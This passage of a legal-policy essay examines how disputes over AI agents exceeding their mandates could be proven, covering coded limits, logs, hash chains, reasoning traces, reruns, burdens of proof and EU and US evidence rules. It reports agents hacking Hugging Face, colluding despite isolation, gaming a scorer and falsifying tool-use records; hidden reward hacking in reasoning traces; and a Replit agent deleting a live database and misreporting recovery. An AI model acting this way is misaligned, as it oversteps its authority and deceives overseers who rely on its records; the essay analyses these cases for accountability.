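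Mandato would also have difficulty because it checks the values that the agent sends to a tool, and a booking tool probably asks for a hotel's identifier, not its distance from a conference. Someone would have to add a distance field and get the figure from a trustworthy map service. If the language model supplied the figure, the deterministic check would depend on the output it was supposed to control.

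A sensible compromise is to use numbers to decide when the agent should ask. The firm could allow automatic booking within 1 km, require confirmation between 1 and 2.5 km, and refuse anything farther. Software can enforce these limits. Under them, the agent would have asked somebody at the firm whether the hotel at 2.1 km was an acceptable walk away.

### When exact limits are worth writing

Exact limits work best for amounts, dates and payees, because these have standard formats and the agent usually has to enter them to complete a purchase. A date check would stop an agent from booking the wrong weekend, and a check on the full price would stop the shopping agents that go over their users' budgets. Deny by default can also prevent acts nobody thought to forbid. If joining the hotel's loyalty scheme required a separate tool, Mandato would block that tool because no grant covered it. But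 if the booking tool had an option for members' rates, the agent could select it unless the drafter had restricted that option too.

The protection also works only if the agent has no other way to act. Mandato would have stopped the PocketOS deletion only if the storage service had refused every command that did not come through Mandato.

Drafting exact terms takes time, and most of that time is wasted because the task would have gone well without them. Few people will define a refund, a route and a list of fees to book one room for three nights. A company that books thousands of rooms can spread the work across its bookings and learn from earlier complaints, and a provider can do the work once for all its users. But users may accept the provider's definitions without thinking about them.

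Strict limits also block purchases that the principal would have welcomed. Under a cap of $200 including fees, the agent must refuse a $201 room next door to the conference, even if the hotel offers a full cash refund. It may then choose a worse room that passes every check. Racioppi accepts that an agent can misuse a permission while satisfying all its conditions, and writes that constraints "bound *authority*, not *judgment*". An agent that passes every check may therefore still have broken its mandate, if the mandate includes a purpose that the checks do not capture.

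A principal who uses coded limits should therefore keep the plain-language instruction beside them and state which prevails if they conflict. Herbert Smith Freehills reports that the Law Commission encouraged parties to smart legal contracts to include similar terms. In the hotel case, the firm could make the coded price cap final and let its written instruction govern everything else. The agent would then have no authority to exceed the cap for a better room, and the provider could not excuse a refund in hotel credit by showing that the price check was passed.

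## What evidence shows what the agent did and why?

An adjudicator needs evidence about the booking whether the firm relies on its sentence about the hotel or on coded limits. Both sides agree on the price, the distance and the refund terms, but they may well disagree about what happened before the payment: whether the agent saw the $25 fee, whether it ever checked the length of the walk, and why it joined the loyalty scheme. Those facts help the adjudicator decide whether the agent should have asked the firm first.

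### The words the agent received

The instruction is the easiest evidence to find, but the text that reached the model may differ from what the user typed. The product may have added standing instructions or replaced a long conversation with a summary. If the summary dropped the user's word "refundable", that requirement never reached the agent, and the complaint is about the product's design. An adjudicator should ask for the model's exact input as well as the user's message.

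The user's copy may be a screenshot, which is now easy to fake. Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) sets out a draft rule on such fakes for the US federal courts, though his committee has not proposed adopting it. Under the draft, a party who alleges that generative AI fabricated an item would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party offering the item would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic. That order suits a chat screenshot because a provider that disputes it can usually produce its own copy of the conversation.

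A signed mandate is harder to dispute because it shows which limit was signed, even if a party later remembers a different one. It doesn't show that the signer understood each field.

### Action logs and hash chains

An action log lists the agent's steps, usually with the time, the tool, the values the agent sent and the result. The hotel log might show that the agent opened a page listing the $25 fee at 10:02 and paid at 10:03. The provider could then no longer argue that the agent couldn't have known about the fee. Missing steps can also be evidence. If a complete log contains no map search and no page giving a distance, the agent probably never checked the walking distance.

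The provider, which is a party to the dispute, often writes and stores this log. According to Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, ordinary logging easily captures an agent's steps, but it is hard to prove that nobody modified the log when a regulator asks six months later.

A hash chain can provide some of that proof. It uses hashes, the digital fingerprints that also protect the merchant's checkout in AP2, and it works because finding two texts with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. Each fingerprint in the chain covers the new entry and the fingerprint before it:

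h<sub>i</sub> = H(e<sub>i</sub>, h<sub>i−1</sub>)

Here e<sub>i</sub> is the new entry, h<sub>i−1</sub> is the previous fingerprint and H is the function that computes the new one. With invented and much shortened fingerprints, the hotel log might look like this:

| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched for hotels | none | 3fa1 |
| 2 | Opened rate page: room $189, fee $25 | 3fa1 | 9c07 |
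| 3 | Paid for the room | 9c07 | e52b |

If someone later deletes the fee from entry 2, that entry's fingerprint changes from 9c07 to, say, 71d8, and no longer matches the value stored in entry 3. To hide the change, the forger has to recalculate entry 3 and every entry after it.

A provider that controls the whole log can do that almost instantly. It could also delete the last few entries, and the shorter chain would still look intact. The firm is protected only if someone outside the provider's control holds a copy of the latest fingerprint. The product could email that fingerprint to the firm with the booking confirmation, at almost no cost.

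Even then, a hash chain can't show that an entry was true when the system wrote it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. In at least 96 of them (roughly 7%), agents had falsified records of their tool use, so that the transcript showed a command that had not run. The examples were small tests and easy to spot, but a hash chain would have preserved each one as a valid entry. Keeping the system that writes the log out of the agent's reach is at least as important as the chain.

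### Records that outsiders keep

The hotel, the card company and any map service the agent used have their own records, which are valuable because neither the agent nor its provider wrote them. The hotel's server records can show which page it sent and whether the fee was on it, and the card company's records can show when the firm paid and how much.

Outsiders also have interests. The hotel, for example, would like to show that it displayed the fee prominently. Its website may have changed since the booking, and its records contain nothing about the firm's instruction unless the agent passed that on. Outsiders' records are most useful for checking the provider's log at particular points, such as the time of payment, because agreement between two records kept by different organisations is more convincing than a long log kept by one. In the Hugging Face case, Wijk and colleagues found that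 the agents' transcripts supported the company's report that it cut off the intruders' access on July 13.

### Proof of action and proof of compliance

If the log is complete, outsiders' records confirm it, and its fingerprints match, the adjudicator knows every step the agent took but still needs evidence of whether this booking was the one the firm asked for.

A party proves what the agent did by comparing the record with events. Proving that the agent complied also requires comparing those events with the mandate, after first deciding what the mandate required. If the mandate specifies a date or a payee, this second comparison is quick, and a good log is almost enough to decide the case. If the mandate includes a vague term such as "walking distance", even a perfect log can't settle a dispute over what the term means.

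This gap is easy to overlook because technical proof is impressive. A provider might present a signed mandate, an intact hash chain and a report that every check passed as proof of compliance. But if the check used the room rate and the firm meant the full price, the agent breached its mandate even though the records are accurate.

Better logging would therefore greatly shorten disputes about what happened, such as when a user denies having approved a payment. It would do little to help resolve the hotel firm's complaint about the fee.

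### Does a reasoning trace show why the agent acted?

A reasoning trace is the text a model produces while working towards an action, and it can be evidence of why the agent made a choice. The hotel agent's trace might contain the sentence "With the fee this is $214, but the limit probably means the room rate," which would show that the agent noticed the ambiguity and went ahead without asking. But a trace may leave out whatever decided the choice, and researchers have measured how often this happens.

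In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' stated reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once without a hint and once with one pointing to a particular answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so an honest account of the reasoning should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

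The same paper tested models trained in settings where they could earn a high score by exploiting a flaw instead of doing the task. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts. In five of the six settings, they mentioned the exploit in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues looked for the problem without planting hints. They asked models paired questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. A model that answers yes to both, with a plausible argument each time, has probably fitted at least one argument to an answer it already favoured. They found this kind of contradiction in 13% of cases for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet looks unreliable in the experiment with hints and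 almost perfect in this one, so no single percentage describes how far a trace can be trusted.

The difficulty of the task explains part of the difference. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, repeated the hint experiment in August 2025 with hints that took real work to use, the models' traces nearly always showed that they had used them. In METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), AI review of GPT-5's reasoning also detected many cases of cheating. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan and colleagues at OpenAI ran 13 evaluations across 24 environments and found that a monitor that read the reasoning did substantially better than one that saw only actions and final outputs.

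These results suggest that what a trace contains is stronger evidence than what it omits. If the hotel agent's trace mentions the fee, that is strong evidence that the agent had processed it, since it had to get the figure from somewhere. But a commission on loyalty memberships could have influenced the agent even if the trace never mentions it. The omission is weak evidence because choosing between two similar rates is an easy task, much closer to the simple hints than to METR's hard ones. A provider that cites an omission to show that something had no influence should have to support the claim with other evidence.

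The models in the 2025 experiments are several generations old, so their percentages should not be applied to a current agent. In the newer traces from the Hugging Face incident, agents often wrote openly about faking their own records and seemed uninterested in altering their written reasoning. These traces show that 2026 models can still record very damaging admissions, but they aren't a controlled test, because an influence that no agent wrote down would not appear in them.

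### The agent's later account of itself

After a bad result, people naturally ask the agent what happened. Its answer should be treated separately from the trace, because the model writes it afterwards, in reply to a question that may suggest an answer. A human assistant can remember some of what they were thinking, whereas a language model usually constructs an explanation that fits the conversation and perhaps a log.

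In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. By his account, posted as it happened, the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had run the commands without permission because it "panicked". It also wrote that a rollback could not restore the data, but Lemkin tried one and it worked.

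The agent's account contained three kinds of statement, which deserve different weight. Anyone could check the deletion against the record. The claim about the rollback could also be checked, and it was false. An adjudicator who accepted it would have treated recoverable data as lost and set the damages far too high. The claim of panic can't be checked. People explain mistakes that way, and a model trained on human writing will produce the same explanation whether or not anything like panic occurred.

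An agent's confession is a useful lead. It can direct an investigator to a command or a file, which is then evidence that doesn't depend on the confession. The confession should carry almost no weight on motive, and providers shouldn't be able to defend themselves with an agent's confident denial either. Furman notes a related difficulty in the US law of evidence. The hearsay rule exists largely because courts want whoever made a statement to be cross-examined. Nobody can cross-examine an AI process, and asking the agent more questions produces more text of the same kind.

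### Running the task again

An investigator can also rerun the same model with the same instruction, settings and tool results, and count how often it takes each action. Models usually generate text partly at random, so the runs may end in different bookings.

Suppose the hotel agent joins the loyalty scheme in 14 of 20 runs. The best estimate of how often it joins in this situation is 70%, but 20 runs is a small sample, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 48% to 85%. Measuring rare errors takes many more runs. If the agent never picks the wrong weekend in 100 attempts, a true error rate of up to about 3% is still plausible, which could mean thousands of such errors for a provider with many users.

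Re-running the agent shows how it tends to behave, but cannot establish what it did on the day of the booking, since an agent that nearly always books correctly may still have booked this room wrongly. Re-runs are more useful for judging whether the provider took enough care, because a provider whose agent joins schemes in most runs could have discovered that by testing.

Reruns can also test motive better than a trace can, using the same method as the hint experiment. If the agent's standing instructions mention a commission on memberships, the investigator can remove that line and run the task again. If the count falls from 14 in 20 to 2 in 20, the line was influencing the agent's choice, whatever it wrote in its reasoning.

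All of this depends on using the same model the agent used. Providers update and retire models often, sometimes without changing the product's name, so a later test may measure a different version. The Hugging Face investigators could not query the internal model mainly responsible, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. A provider that expects disputes should record the exact model version for each task and keep that version available for as long as users can complain. The investigator also needs the web pages as the agent saw them, because the task changes if, for example, a hotel has since changed its fees.

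### Who holds the evidence?

The firm has its conversation, the booking confirmation and a card statement. The provider has nearly everything else, including the standing instructions, the tool results and the full reasoning trace. Many products show the user only a summary of that trace.

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help to identify risks and major modifications, and to monitor the system once it is in use. The Act lists minimum contents only for certain biometric identification systems, and the article does not require a reasoning trace. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations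 that use the systems, although other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period.

These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act so that they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices. A system on the market before the date that applies to it generally falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly.

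A hotel-booking agent is almost certainly not high-risk, so these articles would not help the firm. They don't give even users of high-risk systems a right to see the logs. The July amendments let the AI Office, the EU's enforcement body for many of these systems, order companies to retain data and give access to their systems. But the Office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the Act, so it is a poor source of evidence for a private claim.

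A claimant who sues has stronger ways to get evidence. In US federal courts, a party can demand electronic records that the other side possesses or controls, if they are relevant and the cost is proportionate to the case. It can also subpoena companies outside the lawsuit. These powers cover AI logs. In the copyright litigation over ChatGPT, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, and later that year ordered it to hand over 20 million de-identified conversations.

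No court would order anything similar over $42. For small claims, access to the evidence has to come from the provider's terms or the rules of the body that hears the complaint. The exact input, the action log, the tool results and the model version would be enough for most bookings. The firm should ask the provider to preserve these records as soon as it complains, since routine deletion may otherwise leave the adjudicator to decide which side the missing evidence counts against.

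### Proposed Rule 707

US judges have also been considering when courts should admit AI output. Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would cover AI output that a party offers without an expert witness, if the same conclusion from a human would count as expert testimony. In the redraft that Furman reports, the party would have to show that the output will help the court, that it rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and that those methods were applied reliably. Showing this would ordinarily require an expert, and the party would have to give the other side reasonable notice.

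Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is a long way from taking effect. The advisory committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Department of Justice dissenting (Proskauer, *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*). In May 2026 the committee chose not to recommend action, revised the text and decided to have experts examine it in the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest possible start more than three years away. The committee then scheduled a symposium for October. Its purpose, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, was to consider whether the rule is necessary. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project.

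Rule 707 would probably not apply to an ordinary action log, because a line recording that the agent paid at 10:03 is not an expert opinion. For now, a party can authenticate such a record under Rule 901(b)(9) by showing that the system produces accurate results, or use a certificate under Rule 902(13). Furman's committee stresses that the certificate covers only authenticity, so the other side can still argue that the information is unreliable. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, reports that the committee's academic adviser warned that abolishing Rule 901(b)(9) could have unintended effects on "simple machine-generated evidence", which would seem to include most logs.

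The draft rule fits AI analysis of logs much better. If the provider had a model read the hotel transcript and offered the model's conclusion that the agent had acted reasonably, that conclusion would be an opinion, and the firm could not cross-examine the model. Under the draft's explanatory note, judges should ask what records a system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. An adjudicator outside the federal courts could ask the same questions without waiting for the rule.

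### Finding the facts at OpenAI

The Hugging Face investigation shows what investigators can learn about agents when they have unusually good access. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to analyse the material.

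OpenAI had given the agents a benchmark that required them to break into target software and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Some of the tasks had accidentally been made impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them. An adjudicator who saw only their actions might have guessed that they wanted the answers. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. They also believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a cheat, but OpenAI had not set up that check. An adjudicator could not have learned of this false belief from any action log. Learning how the scorer worked was only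 the most common motive in a large group of agents. Greenblatt (2026) also lists less common ones, such as finding solutions to particular tasks and obtaining shared credentials.

The finding is stronger than a conclusion drawn from one trace, which can omit a lot, because the agents' reasoning, their messages to each other and the projects they worked on all support it. But the finding that matters most for a mandate is that the agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, and joined it anyway. This rules out an honest misreading, whatever their reasons for joining were.

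The investigators don't know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment around the start of July 12. They also could not rule out subtler falsification in the transcripts, since their automated search had missed at least one case they knew about. No one could read more than a thousand very long transcripts in the time available, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". The agreed scope did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

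OpenAI also chose the period under investigation and could remove non-public information from the published report, though the investigators state that the report notes any removal important to their conclusions. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting decisions. OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and the investigators had not seen it beforehand. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's page for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected to the restrictions and called for the kind of access and editorial independence that US transport-accident investigators have.

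The original plan allowed two days on site. After the investigators raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, and they revised their report substantially each time. They learned only on the third visit that a word they had taken for a stage of the agents' project was one agent's name.

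## Who must prove the breach, and how firmly?

The investigators at OpenAI could leave some questions open in their report, but an adjudicator has to rule for one side even when records are missing or contradict each other. Two rules make that possible. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence is not enough. The standard of proof sets how probable a fact must be before the adjudicator may treat it as proven.

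In most civil cases the claimant has to prove the facts its claim depends on, and the defendant has to prove any facts that would excuse its conduct. Suppose the provider in the hotel case alleges that the agent messaged the firm about the $25 fee and that an employee approved the fee. The firm must prove what it instructed and what it paid. The provider must prove the approval, because that is its defence, and if the evidence about the message is evenly balanced, the provider loses on that point.

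The usual civil standard is the balance of probabilities, which US lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence. Schauer and Zeckhauser (1996), in *On the Degree of Confidence for Adverse Decisions*, treat it as a probability of 0.51. Criminal courts require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, which many writers put at 0.9 or higher, though judges are reluctant to give a number. US law also has an intermediate standard, clear and convincing evidence, for some serious civil matters.

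These standards apply to facts. Neither side has to prove what "$200 a night" means, since the adjudicator interprets the phrase. But that interpretation may depend on facts that do need proof, such as whether hotel fees came from another budget under the firm's travel policy and whether the agent could read that policy.

### Where the threshold comes from

The civil standard follows from a short calculation about mistakes. An adjudicator who is unsure can find a breach that never happened, at a cost of A, or miss one that did happen, at a cost of B. Each cost measures how much worse the mistake is than the right decision would have been. If the probability of a breach is p, finding a breach has an expected loss of (1 − p) × A, and rejecting the claim has an expected loss of p × B. Finding a breach is the cheaper choice when

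(1 − p) × A < p × B

which rearranges to

p > A / (A + B)

In the dispute about the approval message, a wrong ruling costs one side or the other $42. The costs are equal, so the threshold is 42/84, or 0.5. Suppose the adjudicator has decided that the cap included fees and thinks there is a 60% chance that nobody approved the extra charge. The expected loss is then $16.80 from upholding the firm's claim and $25.20 from rejecting it, so the firm should win.

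John Kaplan applied this kind of reasoning to trials in 1968. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”*, a set of teaching notes, contrasts his argument with the view that judges and jurors should seek the truth, not maximise utility. These aims conflict less than they seem to, because the adjudicator estimates p from the evidence alone and weighs the consequences of a wrong decision only when deciding what to do about the remaining doubt.

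The harms are harder to estimate because they can extend beyond the two parties. If a provider loses many doubtful claims, it may make its agents ask about every detail, which would annoy all its users. If it wins them, it has less reason to fix its product.

### Withdrawing an agent from service

Suppose a company suspects that its agent has broken its mandate and is deciding whether to withdraw it. Withdrawing a sound agent would cost $9,000 in lost work and replacement, while keeping a faulty one would cost $1,000 in corrections. Withdrawal therefore has the lower expected loss only if the probability that the agent is faulty exceeds 9,000/10,000, or 0.9. At a probability of 0.8, withdrawing the agent has an expected loss of $1,800, compared with $800 for keeping it, so the company does better to keep it, although the same evidence would easily justify refunding a customer.

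With a threshold of 0.9, far fewer than one withdrawal in ten will be a mistake if the company is nearly certain in most of the cases where it acts.

The number also doesn't show that serious consequences always need near-criminal proof. Schauer and Zeckhauser argue that the consequences of a decision should set the standard, and that outside criminal law a probability well below 0.5 can sometimes be enough. They discuss a Vermont police officer whose department reinstated him immediately after a jury acquitted him of sexual harassment. The court had not allowed testimony from four other witnesses who were ready to give similar evidence about him. Schauer and Zeckhauser find it odd that the department followed the criminal verdict when its own decision was about employment.

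The threshold falls when the costs are reversed. If the agent can delete live databases, replacing the agent might cost $1,000 and another deletion $9,000. The formula then gives a threshold of 0.1, so the company should suspend the agent on a fairly weak suspicion.

Schauer and Zeckhauser also defend combining weak accusations. If three users complain about an agent and each complaint independently has a 40% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. That may be enough to withdraw the agent, but it doesn't prove any one user's claim. The calculation is also wrong if the complaints aren't independent, for example because all three users had read the same post.

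### Why an automatic flag proves little

A provider may run a monitor, a program that reads agents' logs and flags apparent breaches. Suppose agents carry out 100,000 tasks and break their mandate in 100 of them. The monitor catches 90% of the real breaches and wrongly flags 1% of the other tasks.

| | Real breach | No breach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
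| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flags (about 8%) are right. The monitor classifies 99% of all tasks correctly, but breaches are so rare that flagging 1% of innocent tasks produces 11 false flags for every true one. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09% for half of the flags to be right, and to about 0.01% for 90% of them to be right.

A flag is much more likely to be right when a user has already complained. Suppose users complain about 1,000 tasks and 200 of the complaints are justified. The same monitor would flag 180 of those 200 tasks and 8 of the other 800, so about 96% of its flags would be right. This assumes that the monitor's false alarm rate is no higher on tasks users complain about than on ordinary ones. That may be optimistic, since the tasks users complain about probably look worse. The complaint also adds little if the provider's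 own alert prompted it.

A party that relies on a flag should therefore have to give the monitor's error rates and estimate how common breaches are in similar cases. A claim that the monitor is 99% accurate doesn't provide either.

### When the law helps the side without the records

Putting the burden on the claimant works well if the claimant can get the evidence. A user of an AI agent often can't, because the provider holds the logs, and a provider that could win by staying silent would have no reason to produce them. The law can order disclosure, presume a fact until the other side disproves it, or let the adjudicator draw a conclusion from the missing record. All of these are milder than making the provider disprove the whole claim.

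*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, combines disclosure with presumptions. It makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products, including software, without proof of fault.

Under article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask for the relevant evidence the defendant has. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also order a party to present its evidence in an understandable form, which matters when a log has thousands of lines.

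Article 10 still makes the claimant prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But the court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused any damage typical of it.

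In complex cases, the court must also presume the defect or the causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but faces "excessive difficulties" in proving it, even after disclosure. It is unclear what this adds in countries where the civil standard is already a balance of probabilities, because a likely fact would seem to meet that standard anyway. It should help more in countries such as Germany, where civil judges normally have to be convinced of a fact. The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions.

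None of this would help the hotel firm, because the directive compensates only natural persons, and only for death or injury, damaged property, and lost or corrupted data. It also excludes data used for professional purposes, so the company that lost its live database in the PocketOS case would have no claim either. A private user whose agent deleted her family photographs might have a claim if the agent lacked the safety she was entitled to expect. Article 15 would stop the provider from excluding that liability in its terms.

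Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December. When Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) surveyed the 27 states in August, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve had drafts, seven had taken early steps and five had made no known progress. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Germany published its act on 27 October, but that Austria still had only a ministry draft on 4 December. A directive does not generally bind private parties until national law gives effect to it, so claimants in late states may have to wait before they can rely on it.

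National versions may also differ. According to Reed Smith, the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties". The directive generally forbids national rules stricter or looser than its own, so courts may have to decide whether those versions are valid.

### What a missing log proves

Article 9 covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal". Under that wording, a provider that has deleted its log might escape the presumption, because it has nothing left to disclose.

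Courts in many countries can fill this gap with an adverse inference, which means concluding that a missing record would have hurt the party that lost it. In US federal courts, under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge may presume that lost electronic data was unfavourable only if the party intended to deprive its opponent of it. A provider that routinely deletes logs after 30 days would normally avoid this inference if it deleted them before anyone complained.

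How much a missing log proves depends on how much more often providers lose logs that would hurt their case than logs that would help it. Suppose the adjudicator initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the hotel agent saw the $25 fee before it paid. If providers lose 20% of damaging logs and 5% of helpful ones, the missing log multiplies the odds by four, which raises the probability to about 63%. If they lose both kinds equally often, the probability stays at 30%.

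If a provider deleted a log after receiving the complaint, an adjudicator might still count the missing log against it, whatever the reason for the deletion, because providers could otherwise gain by keeping no records. But the adjudicator should draw inferences only about what the log would have shown, such as whether the agent saw the fee, and not about what the firm's $200 limit meant.

### Presumptions for agents in Singapore

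The working group that IMDA convened in Singapore suggested presumptions and record-keeping duties for AI agents, but only as ideas for further study. Its members disagreed about whether such measures were needed. Some thought that agents raise familiar problems of proof, which courts can solve case by case. Others thought the problems were much harder and that a claimant may find it nearly impossible to identify what went wrong, because a model's behaviour depends on its training data and nobody can say exactly how much data is enough or how varied it must be.

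The group worked through a hypothetical case. Alice tells her agent to ask before any high-impact action, and later asks it to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. The document with her details is offline, so the agent hacks the cloud company that stores it. According to its reasoning trace, the agent considered this a high-impact action and would have consulted Alice, but judged that she was asleep and the class might fill up. To win in negligence, the cloud company would have to show which party was careless and that the carelessness caused its loss. The possible parties include the model developer, the tool maker, the company that built the agent, and Alice.

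It would be far easier to prove that the agent broke Alice's mandate than to prove negligence. Her instruction and a log of the break-in would be enough, and nobody would have to explain how the model came to behave that way. A user who complains about a broken mandate therefore needs less help with proof, and most of the difficulty disappears if they can get the records, or a presumption about what missing records contain.

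### The provider's objection

Manufacturers have objected to the new European rules. DIHK's *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a submission from the German chambers of commerce, urged legislators to preserve procedural fairness in the disclosure rules. The Bundesrat's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the opinion of the chamber that represents Germany's states, pointed to the costs for manufacturers, especially component makers.

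An agent's provider could object to a presumption of breach. To rebut it, the provider would need detailed records of every task, many of which contain private conversations, and would have to reveal how its product works. Contesting a $42 claim also costs more than paying it, so users could win weak claims just by making them.

The best reply is that the burden should fall on whichever side holds the records. Article 9 lets defendants ask for evidence too. The hotel firm holds its own travel policy and old expense reports, and if it refuses to produce them, the adjudicator should be ready to infer that they favour the provider. The user should also have to prove the instruction and the loss before the burden shifts. A presumption that the provider can rebut still rewards careful providers, whereas members of the Singapore group worried that strict liability would treat them the same as careless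 ones.

The point about privacy is stronger, because providers shouldn't have to keep every conversation for years in case somebody complains. A fixed period for complaints, perhaps 90 days, would solve most of this. Providers would keep the records for that long, and after that missing records would count against nobody. Providers would still pay some weak claims because they are cheap to pay, as retailers already do with refunds.

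### Decide afresh, or accept any tenable reading?

Even when the facts are certain, an adjudicator has to choose how much weight to give the agent's understanding of its mandate. The adjudicator can either decide afresh what the mandate meant or accept the agent's reading if it was tenable, even if the adjudicator would have read the words differently.

Courts already take the second approach to arbitrators, private judges whose powers come from the parties' agreement. An arbitrator, like an agent, has limited authority, and the losing side often complains that the arbitrator went beyond it. Section 10(a)(4) of the US Federal Arbitration Act lets a court set aside an award if the arbitrators "exceeded their powers".

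The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Oxford Health Plans LLC v. Sutter* (2013). John Sutter, a paediatrician, claimed that Oxford, a health insurer, had underpaid him and other doctors. His contract banned any "civil action" over disputes and sent "all such disputes" to arbitration. Both sides asked the arbitrator whether this allowed a class arbitration, in which Sutter could claim on behalf of all the doctors. The arbitrator thought it did, because the clause sent to arbitration everything it kept out of court, including class actions. Oxford replied that the clause sent only disputes to arbitration, and that a class action is a procedure rather than a dispute.

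Justice Kagan, writing for a unanimous court, would consider only whether the arbitrator had interpreted the contract at all, not whether the interpretation was right. "The arbitrator's construction holds, however good, bad, or ugly", she wrote. She contrasted the case with *Stolt-Nielsen* (2010), in which the parties had formally accepted that they never reached an agreement about class arbitration. With no agreement on the point to interpret, the arbitrators had imposed their own idea of good policy, so the court set their decision aside.

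The New York Convention, the 1958 treaty on enforcing foreign arbitral awards, has a similar rule. Under article V(1)(c), a court may refuse to enforce an award that decides matters outside what the parties submitted to arbitration. The party resisting the award has to prove that it does so, and courts generally don't use the article to recheck how the arbitrator read the contract. If the court can separate those matters from the rest of the award, it may enforce the rest. An adjudicator could likewise uphold the hotel room booking and cancel the loyalty membership.

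Under the test in *Sutter*, the provider would win on the fee, since "$200 a night" can be read as the room rate. It might also win on the credit-only refund, because a court can't set aside an award for even a serious error of interpretation. This test is more generous than the reasonable-reading test, which requires a reading that a reasonable person could have adopted. But the *Sutter* test would not protect an agent that never checked the hotel's distance, because that agent had not interpreted "walking distance" at all. A provider that asks for deference should therefore have to prove that the agent had an interpretation of the instruction when it acted.

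### Has an agent earned an arbitrator's deference?

Kagan deferred mainly because the parties had "bargained for" the arbitrator's reading. Both had agreed that he would settle what their contract meant and had accepted the risk that he would get it wrong. She also wanted arbitration to remain a quick way to end disputes, which full appeals would prevent.

Neither reason applies to a booking agent. The firm bargained for a hotel room and never agreed to be bound by the agent's reading of its instructions. The agent heard no arguments, and its provider may have to pay if that reading was wrong. The adjudicator's hearing is the first, so there is no earlier one for deference to protect.

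The better argument for deference is that people use agents so that they don't have to make every choice themselves. An adjudicator who knows how the booking turned out may also expect more of the agent than the user asked for. If the firm had written "book whichever hotel near the conference you think best", the adjudicator should not replace the agent's choice with another. But an adjudicator who reads that instruction afresh will reach the same conclusion, because the instruction itself lets the agent choose the hotel. It doesn't let the agent decide whether a price limit covers fees.

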